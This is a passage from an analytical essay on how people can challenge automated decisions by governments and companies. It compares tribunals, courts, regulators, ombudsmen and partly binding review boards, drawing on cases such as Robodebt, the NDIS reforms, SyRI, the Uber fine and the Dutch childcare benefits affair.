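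The NDIA replied that the system was not automated, because trained assessors would conduct the interviews. NDIS's *a new way of planning* likewise promises that trained staff will always approve plans. This is weak reassurance if the person approving a plan cannot change the figure in it.

#### The current position

The government's later account, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (January 2026), gives the tribunal a larger role. The tribunal "stands in the shoes of the original decision maker" and has the same powers. It can check whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the budget rules correctly. It can also arrange for all or part of the assessment to be replaced.

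This is compatible with what the managers told their staff, even though it sounds like full merits review. A tribunal deciding in an official's place has only the official's powers, so it cannot depart from a correctly calculated budget if the official could not.

Suppose an assessment accurately records that a woman needs help to turn over in bed at night, but the budget rules give her fewer hours of support than she needs. Today the tribunal could add the hours if it considered them reasonable and necessary. Under the new method, it might find that the assessment was accurate and the official had followed the rules, and so have nothing to correct. A replacement assessment would be unlikely to help her, and the department warns that one can lower a person's assessed needs as well as raise them.

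None of this has started. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, moves the start for adults to April 2027 and expects the transition to finish by December 2030. It says that participants will keep their review and appeal rights. But officials were still writing the budget rules and asking the public when the agency should have to arrange a replacement assessment. The answers will largely determine what an appeal can achieve, so the reported restriction has not clearly been abandoned, although it is not in force.

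The tool itself is also in dispute. The consultation paper describes the assessment method as independently validated. *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports on a Senate submission that disputes this. A tribunal allowed to check only the inputs and the arithmetic could do little for an applicant who proved that the tool worked badly for her kind of disability.

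Any formula for setting budgets will misjudge some people with unusual needs, and they would lose most if nobody could depart from its result. The government does have a serious argument for standard budgets. In its January paper, it says that the lack of a standard assessment has led to inconsistent decisions and more disputes, and that the present approach can be difficult, costly and slow. Case-by-case appeals can also be unfair to people who don't appeal, because someone with a lawyer and stamina may win support that a neighbour with the same needs goes without.

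#### The August 2026 law

A separate law on the scheme passed on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). *NDIS ‘Future Generations’ Bill* (2026), a guide by the Justice and Equity Centre, a legal group, to the bill as introduced in May, lists several decisions that participants could not get reviewed, including moving a person to a new-style plan and automatically renewing an old one.

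The minister can also cut funding for a whole category of support. In one of the government's examples, officials assess a person's reasonable and necessary community support at A$44,000, but a ministerial limit reduces the amount available to A$30,000. No tribunal could restore the A$14,000, because the minister would impose the limit through a legislative instrument that covers everyone in the category.

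The Senate's amendments also improved review for participants whose requests go unanswered. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that if the NDIA does not answer a request for a plan reassessment within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, and the participant can then seek review.

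The debt amendments read like a response to Robodebt. The NDIA must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and then explain any decision to recover the money. The bill had also proposed to turn a paid claim into a debt whenever the person failed to keep the required record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warned that this could be "a very blunt instrument" (Parliamentary Library, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). People without the required record can now offer other evidence that they received the service.

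### Moves towards a federal law

Australia has so far regulated automated decisions one statute at a time, as the disability bill shows. As introduced, the bill let the head of the NDIA use computers to pay or reject claims and to approve existing-style plans, and the minister could add other kinds of decision by legislative instrument. In return, the agency would have to publish how a program makes any "evaluative judgements", tell people when a computer had made certain decisions about them, and be able to override a wrong result.

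The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, told the Senate inquiry that the bill contained "hidden limitations on internal and external review". Santow and Sacher (2026), who work there, found it "baffling" that the bill offered so few safeguards in such a sensitive area. They wanted the bill to specify more clearly which decisions are safe to automate. The department's summary of the final Senate amendments lists no change to the automation powers.

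In May, almost three years after the royal commission called for a consistent framework, the Justice and Equity Centre noted that no set of safeguards yet covered the whole government. In July, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead an effort to regulate the practice.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions and give affected people a meaningful explanation. High-risk systems would need a human override. With some exceptions, the bill would stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, and it would keep existing routes to review.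 It would also create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them.

Parts of Chaney's bill could have shortened Robodebt. A letter explaining that the department had divided a year's income by 26 would have immediately shown many people why their debts were wrong. A ban on unlawful automation would have added less, because the scheme was already unlawful and the difficulty was getting anyone to act on that. The audit power is probably the most useful part, because it lets an auditor examine the cases of people who never appeal, and the tribunal keeps its power over appeals. The bill needs government support to pass the House of Representatives.

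### The constitutional objection

Australia's constitution limits Parliament's power to make review binding. Only courts may exercise the judicial power of the Commonwealth, which includes giving final, enforceable rulings on people's existing legal rights. Federal judges have secure tenure, while tribunal members usually serve for fixed terms.

The leading case is *Brandy v Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (1995). The commission, which was not a court, heard complaints of racial discrimination and could decide that one person should compensate another. A 1992 amendment required it to register its decisions with the Federal Court. Once registered, a decision took effect as if the court had ordered it, unless the losing side sought a review in time. The High Court struck this arrangement down because no judge decided anything at registration, so in substance the commission was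 issuing court orders. Parliament repealed the arrangement, and complainants who wanted an enforceable result had to prove their case again before the Federal Court.

Tribunals such as the AAT and its successor avoid this problem because they belong to the executive branch. When the tribunal replaces a refusal of a benefit with a grant, it uses the official's own statutory power, and the result legally counts as the agency's decision. The statute requires the agency to carry it out, and if the agency refuses, the person can ask a court to compel it. The tribunal must interpret the law to decide a case, but the courts have the final say on whether its interpretation is right.

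This answer works well for disputes with government agencies. It would be much harder to apply to private companies, because a federal tribunal that ordered a bank to compensate a customer for a faulty automated decision would not be remaking an official's decision. The objection also depends on Australia's strict separation of powers. Britain has no equivalent rule, and its main tribunals are part of the judicial system.

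The same limit helps to explain what happened to Carney's rulings. He could decide what the department should do about a particular debt, but he could not make a final declaration that averaging was unlawful for everyone. Parliament could give such rulings wider effect without turning the tribunal into a court, for example by requiring an agency that loses on a point affecting many people either to appeal within a fixed time or to apply the ruling to similar cases. This duty would probably be valid under *Brandy*, since it would come from the statute and the agency could still ask a court to decide the point. If it had existed in March 2017, the department would have had to defend averaging in public or stop using it.

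## The case for courts and regulators instead of a new body

Neither an ombudsman's report nor a series of tribunal rulings stopped Robodebt, which ended only after a case reached the Federal Court. People who would rather strengthen courts and regulators than set up another review body can cite this history. A higher court's ruling on a point of law also settles that point for later cases, and in some countries a court can strike down a whole system. Courts can also order a government to disclose documents. Regulators can inspect an organisation without waiting for a lawsuit, and many can fine it.

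A new board could also delay court challenges to the software. English courts usually refuse to hear a judicial review claim while the person has another adequate remedy. A board with power to correct individual decisions would therefore become an extra stage before court, and the software would go on deciding everyone else's cases in the meantime. This objection is weaker against an advisory board, because a judge is less likely to regard advice as an adequate remedy.

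In *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, compares judicial review with enforcement by Britain's data protection regulator. He thinks courts produce firmer and more predictable law, while a regulator has more technical expertise and can settle problems informally.

### How judicial review reaches an automated decision

Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, groups the legal errors a court looks for on judicial review into illegality, irrationality and unfair procedure.

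Illegality includes acting without the necessary power. In 2017 a British tax tribunal found that a £100 penalty for a late return was invalid because a computer had issued it and the statute required an officer to do so. Parliament later changed the law. In the Australian case *Pintarich*, most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. An officer could therefore later make a decision less generous to the taxpayer.

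Officials also act illegally if they "fetter" a discretion, that is, apply a rule so rigidly that they refuse to consider an unusual case. This is an obvious danger with software that always gives the same answer to the same inputs. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli et al.) warns that officials who trust a system blindly risk fettering their discretion or improperly handing it over to it. But the argument works only if the law gave the official a discretion, which Australia's aged-care assessors do not have.

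A decision is irrational if it falls outside the range of reasonable responses, which is hard to prove. A procedure is unfair if, for example, the public body does not hear from the person affected or does not give reasons when the law requires them. English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. Sales would let agencies explain an automated decision afterwards, since software often cannot produce reasons immediately, but he wants judges to examine closely any explanation that the responsible official cannot give personally.

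### Officials who sign what a system recommends

An official who signs off on a system's recommendation may make a decision that is lawful in form while knowing almost nothing about whether the system works. The best legal tool for this problem is the rule that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The rule comes from a 1976 House of Lords case about grammar schools. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with a plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He had not found out whether it could manage without them, and the Lords ruled against him.

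Huq argued in December 2026 that this *Tameside* duty should cover the AI system as well as the facts of the case. If an official relies heavily on a system's recommendation, reasonable inquiry would include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. An official who stops a claimant's payments because software flagged a probable fraud would need some idea of how often such flags are wrong. Sales similarly suggested in 2025 that the duty could require an authority to examine the risk of bias in a system it chooses to use.

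These are arguments about how judges should develop the law, and neither author cites a ruling that has applied *Tameside* in this way. The closest case is *Bridges*, which concerned South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had broken its equality duty by failing to check the software for racial bias, and that the developer's wish for commercial secrecy did not excuse this. That duty is statutory and concerns discrimination, so it would not obviously help someone whose benefits stopped because a system was inaccurate for everybody.

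The *Tameside* standard is also low. Under a 2014 ruling that Huq discusses, judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were enough, not merely because further checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights, but Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about reliability becomes more central as officials rely more on the system. Even on Huq's view, an agency that commissioned a competent study and read it would probably have done its duty, whether or not the system was right about a particular person.

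### The Dutch fraud-detection system

The Dutch case about SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) is the clearest example of a court stopping a whole system. Public bodies used SyRI to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. They could pool 17 categories of personal data, including work, tax, housing and debt records. The system added points to a score for each sign of possible fraud and produced a potential hit when the score passed a threshold. Analysts then checked the hits and could issue a "risk report", which marked a person as worth investigating and could stay on a register for two years without the person knowing.

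A coalition of civil society groups and two individuals sued the Dutch state over SyRI in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. They said SyRI was a dragnet that might use self-learning software. The state replied that the system used a simple decision tree to compare existing records. The Hague District Court (2020) could not tell who was right, because the state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators in case people changed their behaviour to avoid detection.

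The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with privacy. But without knowing how the model worked, they could not confirm that each interference was proportionate or rule out bias. Bias was a concern because the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. They held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They declared it to have no binding effect, as The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains. The government did not appeal.

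No ombudsman or tribunal in the earlier cases achieved as complete a result. The claimants did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been hard because people did not know they were on the register. They also did not have to show how the software worked, because the state's secrecy counted against the state.

Part of the court's reasoning, though, supports the case for a new review body. The court criticised the lack of a full check by an independent third party before each project. An existing steering group gave only non-binding advice, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. Parliament could also legislate again, and in 2024 it passed a broader law on data sharing that critics called "Super SyRI".

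### The Houston teachers

A federal court in Texas dealt with similar secrecy in May 2017. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by comparing their pupils' progress on tests with what a statistical model predicted. A private company calculated the scores and kept its method secret. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, and their union sued.

Teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The judge refused to dismiss the claim that this violated the constitutional right to due process, which entitles public employees with protected jobs to a fair procedure before they lose them. The district accepted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everybody else's. The judge thought the proper remedy for such a policy would be to overturn it, which would leave the company's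 trade secrets intact.

This pretrial ruling was not a final judgment. The parties settled that October, when the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify and paid the union's legal costs of US$237,000.

The teachers' union won its challenge to the secrecy of the scoring but lost its argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. On reliability, the constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and better teaching, and the judge thought a blunt and marginally useful method could meet that test. An agency can respond to this kind of ruling by publishing its formula, as Australia's health department did with its aged-care algorithm in October 2026, and keep using it even if it produces poor results.

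### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically cutting off drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent closure. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. It considered the effect on drivers significant because they could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

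Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions to deactivate drivers first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human review, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and that no court has yet given a final ruling.

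The case shows that a regulator can help people who could not afford to sue. A French human rights group complained on behalf of 171 drivers, and the regulator in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, investigated practices that affected far more people. The fine was also significant for a company of Uber's size. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of worldwide turnover, a little under half of the legal maximum.

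But the drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came six years later. None of it goes directly to them, so a driver who lost months of income would have to claim compensation from Uber separately. A court was quicker in this instance. A small group of drivers brought their own case, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that some of Uber's deactivations for suspected fraud were automated decisions, because human involvement was little more than symbolic.

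The appeal could take years more. Uber is still contesting fines of €10 million and €290 million that the same authority imposed in 2023 and 2024. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under EU data protection law had been annulled or was under challenge. The Dutch authority also rarely imposes fines, and did so in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023.

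### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The strongest evidence against relying on courts also comes from the Netherlands. During the 2010s the Dutch tax service wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many others to repay large sums over small mistakes. A self-learning risk model helped select applications for checking, and for a time one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then decided whether to stop or reclaim the money.

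The recovery rule was harsh. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 in a year, of which the state paid €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If the parents could prove payment of only €1,500, the tax service reclaimed the whole €10,000 rather than a share of it.

Many parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, upheld this all-or-nothing practice for years. Its judges read the legislation as leaving the tax service no choice, so they did not ask whether the result was proportionate. Lower courts mostly followed them. In October 2019 the division changed course, though the statute had not changed. It ruled that the tax service could base the benefit on what parents had actually paid, and could reduce a repayment after weighing its effect on the family.

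A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it criticised the administrative courts along with ministers, officials and parliament. The government resigned the next month. In 2021 the division reviewed its own rulings and accepted that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

Supporters of courts value precedent because one correct ruling can protect thousands of people. But in this affair, courts applied the same wrong reading of the law to every parent who appealed.

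Judges also learned little about the risk model from the appeals, because they could decide whether a mother had paid her share of the fees without asking why the tax service had picked her out. The data protection authority examined the selection system and found in July 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax service €2.75 million in 2021, after the affair had brought down the government.

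In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, whose role is advisory, criticised the unjust treatment of 232 families who had used one childminding agency and recommended compensation. The families were still waiting for it when the court changed its mind more than two years later. The affair shows that judges can share an agency's mistake about what the law requires, and that an independent reviewer outside the court system has real value when they do. An ombudsman alone might not have been enough, though, because journalists and a few persistent members of parliament did much to expose the affair.

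The outcomes of SyRI and the childcare appeals differed mainly because of what was challenged and under which law, and had little to do with how sympathetic the victims were. In SyRI, organisations challenged the legislation itself under a human rights treaty that requires proportionality. In the childcare appeals, each parent challenged a single decision, and the judges thought the statute required that decision.

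### Cost, time and technical knowledge

Someone bringing a judicial review in England must apply promptly, and within three months at most unless the court allows longer. A person may need most of that time to discover that software was involved. Sales thinks that this deadline and other ordinary rules could create "near-insuperable impediments" to challenging an opaque system, and wants judges to extend the deadline more readily.

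The claimant must then show an arguable case, usually without seeing the agency's internal papers. Courts normally rely on the public body's duty of candour instead of ordering disclosure. This duty requires the body to explain the relevant facts fully, even if they harm its defence. Sales would apply it before the claim begins when the dispute concerns an automated system. The parties may also need to call and cross-examine technical experts, which is unusual in judicial review and would add to the cost. In England the loser normally pays much of the winner's costs as well. The expense of litigation helps explain why a union paid for the Houston case, campaign groups brought SyRI and a legal aid body supported the Robodebt claimants.

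Whether a court can strike down a whole system depends on the country. *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making* (Gontarz, 2023) explains that Polish administrative courts can cancel an individual decision but not the system behind it. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of help, and kept its questionnaire and algorithm secret. The Constitutional Tribunal, not an administrative court, declared the rules on data collection unconstitutional in 2018.

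English judges have more freedom but use it cautiously. According to Sales, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a policy is unlawful if it will plainly lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. The judges rejected a looser test based on an unacceptable risk of unfairness, partly because courts are badly placed to do statistical exercises. That is a problem for anyone challenging an algorithm, because its faults may be visible only in statistics. Sales argues that software, unlike an ordinary policy, produces a fixed result, so a wrong answer in one case must come from the system. The cause could instead be a wrong entry by a member of staff, but Sales's reasoning could still let one well-investigated case expose a fault affecting thousands.

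A claimant who wins may still not get the system switched off. English courts have discretion over remedies, and Sales expects them to look for orders that do not force a public authority to scrap "an expensive and generally effective AI system". A court might give the authority time to repair it. That could be sensible for a small fault, but people whose cases the system gets wrong in the meantime would have to bring their own claims.

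### Specialist judges, experts and collective actions

Supporters of courts answer that most of these weaknesses are procedural, and that reforming procedure is easier than building an institution. Britain already has a specialist tribunal that hears appeals against its data protection regulator. It can re-examine the merits, and Sales notes that it is used to hearing technical witnesses and deciding disputed facts. Giving more automated decisions to judges with that experience would reduce the problem of courts lacking technical expertise, but it would not help where a statute requires a harsh result.

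Courts could also appoint a neutral expert instead of relying on rival witnesses. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, Sales suggests making the public authority explain how the system works, because it holds the information. The Hague court did something similar in SyRI when it counted the state's silence against the state.

Collective actions let many people share the cost of a case. Australia's class action over Robodebt covered hundreds of thousands of people who would never have sued alone. Since 2020 Dutch law has allowed organisations to claim damages for a whole group. Sales says that England's Administrative Court has no formal process for examining claims about the same algorithm together, and suggests that it choose pilot cases or borrow techniques from group litigation. A collective action would probably have helped the Dutch parents by showing the judges the pattern of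 recoveries instead of one family's receipts at a time. The judges might still have read the law the same way.

Even Sales does not think courts can do all this without a new institution. He has proposed an expert commission of programmers, lawyers and ethicists that could inspect confidential code, certify systems before public bodies adopt them, and advise courts. Gontarz favours a similar model from the European Law Institute, a body that drafts proposals for European law. An agency would assess the effects of a high-risk system before using it, and an independent expert board would audit the assessment. Members of the public could complain to a supervisory authority and then challenge its decision in court. The institute suggests giving the supervisory role to existing data protection authorities, so the plan would need the expert board but no new regulator.

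## Boards whose rulings bind only one side or part of a dispute

Several busy schemes fall between an ombudsman's advice and a tribunal's order. A British bank must obey a financial ombudsman's decision only if the customer accepts it. An American health insurer must pay when an outside reviewer finds a treatment necessary, but a patient who loses may still be able to sue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has promised to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but only to consider its advice on policy. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform must take part in a dispute brought by a user, but the result does not bind it.

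These arrangements are appealing because the weaker party gets a quick answer without giving up much. They can also bind private companies, which the *Brandy* case made difficult for Australian tribunals. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority is a company and not a court, but it can bind banks because their licences require them to join and its rules form a contract with them.

| Scheme | Who can start a case | Who pays | Who must obey |
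|---|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | A customer or small business that has already complained to the firm | Financial firms, through a levy and case fees | The firm, up to a cap, if the customer accepts |
| US external medical review | A patient or their representative, usually after appealing to the insurer | The insurer; some states charge the patient a small fee | The insurer |
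| Meta's Oversight Board | A user who has used up Meta's own appeals, or Meta; the Board chooses which cases to hear | Meta, through a trust | Meta, on the post but not on policy |
| EU dispute bodies (Article 21) | A user who lost content or an account, or who reported someone else's content | Mostly the platform; the user pays little or nothing | Nobody |

### The Financial Ombudsman Service

Parliament set up the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. If a customer is dissatisfied with a firm's answer to a complaint, or the firm takes longer than eight weeks to answer, an investigator looks at the case. Either side can then ask an ombudsman to decide it. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and can order steps that a court could not. Only the customer, not the firm, can choose whether to accept the decision, and the ombudsman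 sets a date for doing so. If the customer accepts, the decision is final for both sides. If the customer rejects it or does not reply, it binds neither side, and the customer can still go to court.

A single decision can be partly binding and partly advisory. The ombudsman can order a firm to pay compensation up to a limit, but can only recommend that it pay the rest. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *FCA confirms increase* puts the limit at £455,000 from April 2026, for events since April 2019. Suppose bad advice cost a customer £600,000. If she accepted the decision, the firm would have to pay £455,000 but could refuse to pay the other £145,000. She could not then sue for the difference. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2014 that accepting an award prevents a court claim over the same complaint, according to a solicitors' association's case note, LCCSA's *Clark & Anor v In Focus Asset Management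 & Tax Solutions Ltd* (2014). To sue for the full amount, she would have to reject the decision and give up the certain £455,000.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) reports 214,872 new cases and 224,261 resolved cases. Firms, apart from eight large groups with their own arrangement, pay £650 for each case after their third in a year, whether they win or lose. This gives them a reason to settle small complaints. *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reports that the service found for the customer in 30% of cases, down from 34% the year before. These figures group complaints by product and do not separate automated decisions from the rest.

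A complaint about NatWest shows how little an ombudsman may learn about an automated decision. In November 2024 the bank's credit scoring refused a customer, Mr O, an extra £45,000 on his mortgage. Staff told him he could only reapply in three to six months. Section 231 of the Act lets ombudsmen demand information and documents, but NatWest told the ombudsman service it had no information on why he had failed the scoring.

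In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5826587*, the ombudsman, Esther Absalom-Gough, accepted that a bank could keep its lending criteria from customers and competitors. She still expected NatWest to show her service why it had turned Mr O down, and she criticised it for not having a person reconsider the application. She awarded him £500 for distress and inconvenience, but not the £13,000 he said he had lost by borrowing elsewhere. His credit card debt had more than doubled since his first application, and she thought an underwriter would probably have refused him too.

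Only Mr O received an award, though the same scoring system had presumably refused other people without leaving a reason. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5705998*, a customer whom HSBC had refused a £20,000 loan asked the service to consider how automated lending affected consumers generally. The ombudsman replied that only the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), could do that. Another customer, who blamed "bots" for a refusal, went to the FCA after losing at the ombudsman. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *202400399* (2024) records that the FCA treated this as a complaint about its own rules.

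Having a person review the decision may not help much either. In *DRN-5720066*, on a complaint about the bank RBS, Burgess-Cade (2025) agreed that any human reviewer would still have to follow the bank's lending policy.

The service tries to decide similar cases consistently. Since September 2025 its caseworkers have used standard sets of questions for three common kinds of complaint. The service also refers firms to regulators if the firms fail to learn from its decisions. A bill that the government introduced in May 2026 would require the service to ask for the FCA's view when a case may have wider implications, and would give the FCA more tools for compensating large groups of people.

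### External review of insurance denials

When an American health insurer refuses on medical grounds to pay for care, the patient can get a binding second opinion. Rules under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, normally require an appeal to the insurer first. If that fails, the patient has four months to ask for an external review. An independent review organisation then has a clinician read the medical records, the policy and the insurer's reasons, and make a fresh decision. This takes up to 45 days, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. If the patient wins, the insurer must provide cover immediately, even if it plans to go to court. Formally the decision binds the patient too, except where state or federal law offers another remedy.

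The reviewing clinician can decide whether the patient needed the care without seeing the insurer's software. This makes such disputes easier to review than disputes about credit scoring, where the right answer depends largely on how much risk the lender is willing to take. But a reviewer who never sees the software cannot find out why it went wrong, and the ruling covers only one patient. The insurer can pay that claim and go on refusing similar ones until a regulator or a court intervenes.

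In the best-known court case about algorithmic denials, the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. The program belongs to UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The families alleged that UnitedHealth had used the estimates to override doctors, and that more than 90% of the resulting denials were wrong because that share was reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth says that the program guides care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the families' contract claims go ahead and dismissed most of the others.

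Very few patients with denied claims reach an outside reviewer. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, covers plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers offering these plans denied about 85 million claims for care within their networks in 2024. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and the insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. At least 5,881 cases went to external review, about one for every 14,500 denials.

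Many of the 85 million would not have qualified. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave concerned medical necessity, while a quarter were administrative, such as missing information. Some people probably also did not appeal because they did not know they could. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they could legally appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. KFF could not calculate how often external reviewers reversed a denial, because the government withholds small numbers from the published data.

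### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board began work in 2020, with academics, journalists and civil society figures as members. Its power over Meta comes from a charter that Meta wrote, not from statute. It checks whether the company followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments in removing a post or leaving it up. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes full decisions, rapid decisions for emergencies, and summary decisions for cases in which Meta reversed its decision after the Board had selected them. All three kinds bind Meta. Under the charter, the company has seven days to comply unless doing so could break the law, and it must consider whether it can apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context.

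An early case shows which parts of the Board's rulings bind Meta. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it detected nudity, although Meta's rules allowed such pictures for health awareness. Meta restored the post once the Board took the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board still ruled against Meta. It could require Meta to keep the post up, but it could only recommend that Meta improve how its software read words on images and tell users when software had removed their posts. The Board learned about the software mainly from Meta's answers to its questions.

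Those recommendations matter more than the rulings for anyone whose post never reaches the Board. Meta had responded to 326 of them by December 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), though a response can be a refusal. In 2023, the Board received nearly 400,000 appeals from users and issued just over 50 decisions, according to its report for that year. Around 90% of those decisions went against Meta's original action.

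### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets people in the EU take a dispute with a platform to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage in good faith, unless the same dispute has already been resolved. The body cannot impose a binding settlement, and either side can still go to court. But if the body sides with the user, the platform must pay all the fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

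One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It accepts disputes about posts removed and accounts suspended in the previous six months, and about harmful content that a platform has left up. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) shows that the centre received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months, to August 2025. It found more than 3,300 of them within its scope and decided over 1,500. In more than three-quarters of the cases it decided, it overturned the platform's decision.

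Some of those were wins by default. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that the total includes cases in which the centre ruled for the user after the platform did not send the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe has since complained that platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. In these cases, the reviewer can see neither the post nor the software that flagged it.

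Ruling against a party that withholds evidence worked well in the Dutch SyRI case because the court could then strike down the legislation. But a platform that loses by default at the centre can leave the account closed. The centre says its cases are beginning to show patterns of badly applied policies, though it can only report them.

The user may also be able to use the platform's own complaints system or go to a data protection authority or a court. De Gregorio and Demková (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, argue that the EU's digital laws have multiplied remedies without making clear how they fit together, and that the institutions involved should cooperate more closely. A person locked out of an account has to work out which route suits the complaint, and the quickest route leads only to advice.

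### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Like the aged-care review figures, a figure such as "more than three-quarters overturned" is not an error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), has the best figures for seeing how much this matters. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older people.

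In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For denials by naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests, the figure was 97%. (The inspector general did not examine whether an algorithm was responsible.)

Out of every 1,000 requests, the insurers denied 120. Patients appealed about 22 of the denials and won about 21. Nobody reviewed the other 98, so the 95% reversal rate is compatible with an error rate among all denials anywhere from about 17%, if all 98 were right, to 99%, if none were. The lawsuit over nH Predict treats a similar figure as an error rate. The inspector general was more careful, concluding that some patients had been denied necessary care and that the unappealed denials were a concern.

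Even the 17% figure is right only if every reversal corrected a mistake. Some reversals follow new paperwork from the doctor. An insurer may also reverse a denial because, in Medicare Advantage, any denial it upholds goes automatically to an outside reviewer.

A patient with a confident doctor and a persistent relative is also more likely to appeal than one who lives alone, whatever the merits of their cases. Money also matters, because few patients could pay for a nursing-facility stay themselves while they appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that traditional Medicare paid an average of US$16,000 per stay in 2023.

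Each stage of appeal also affects which cases reach the next. Across all kinds of care, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that patients appealed in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The outside reviewer at the next stage received 165,000 appeals in 2022 and reversed 3%, according to The Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation. The two figures cover different years and a different mix of care, but one would expect a gap that wide if insurers concede most of the strong cases and send on the weak ones.

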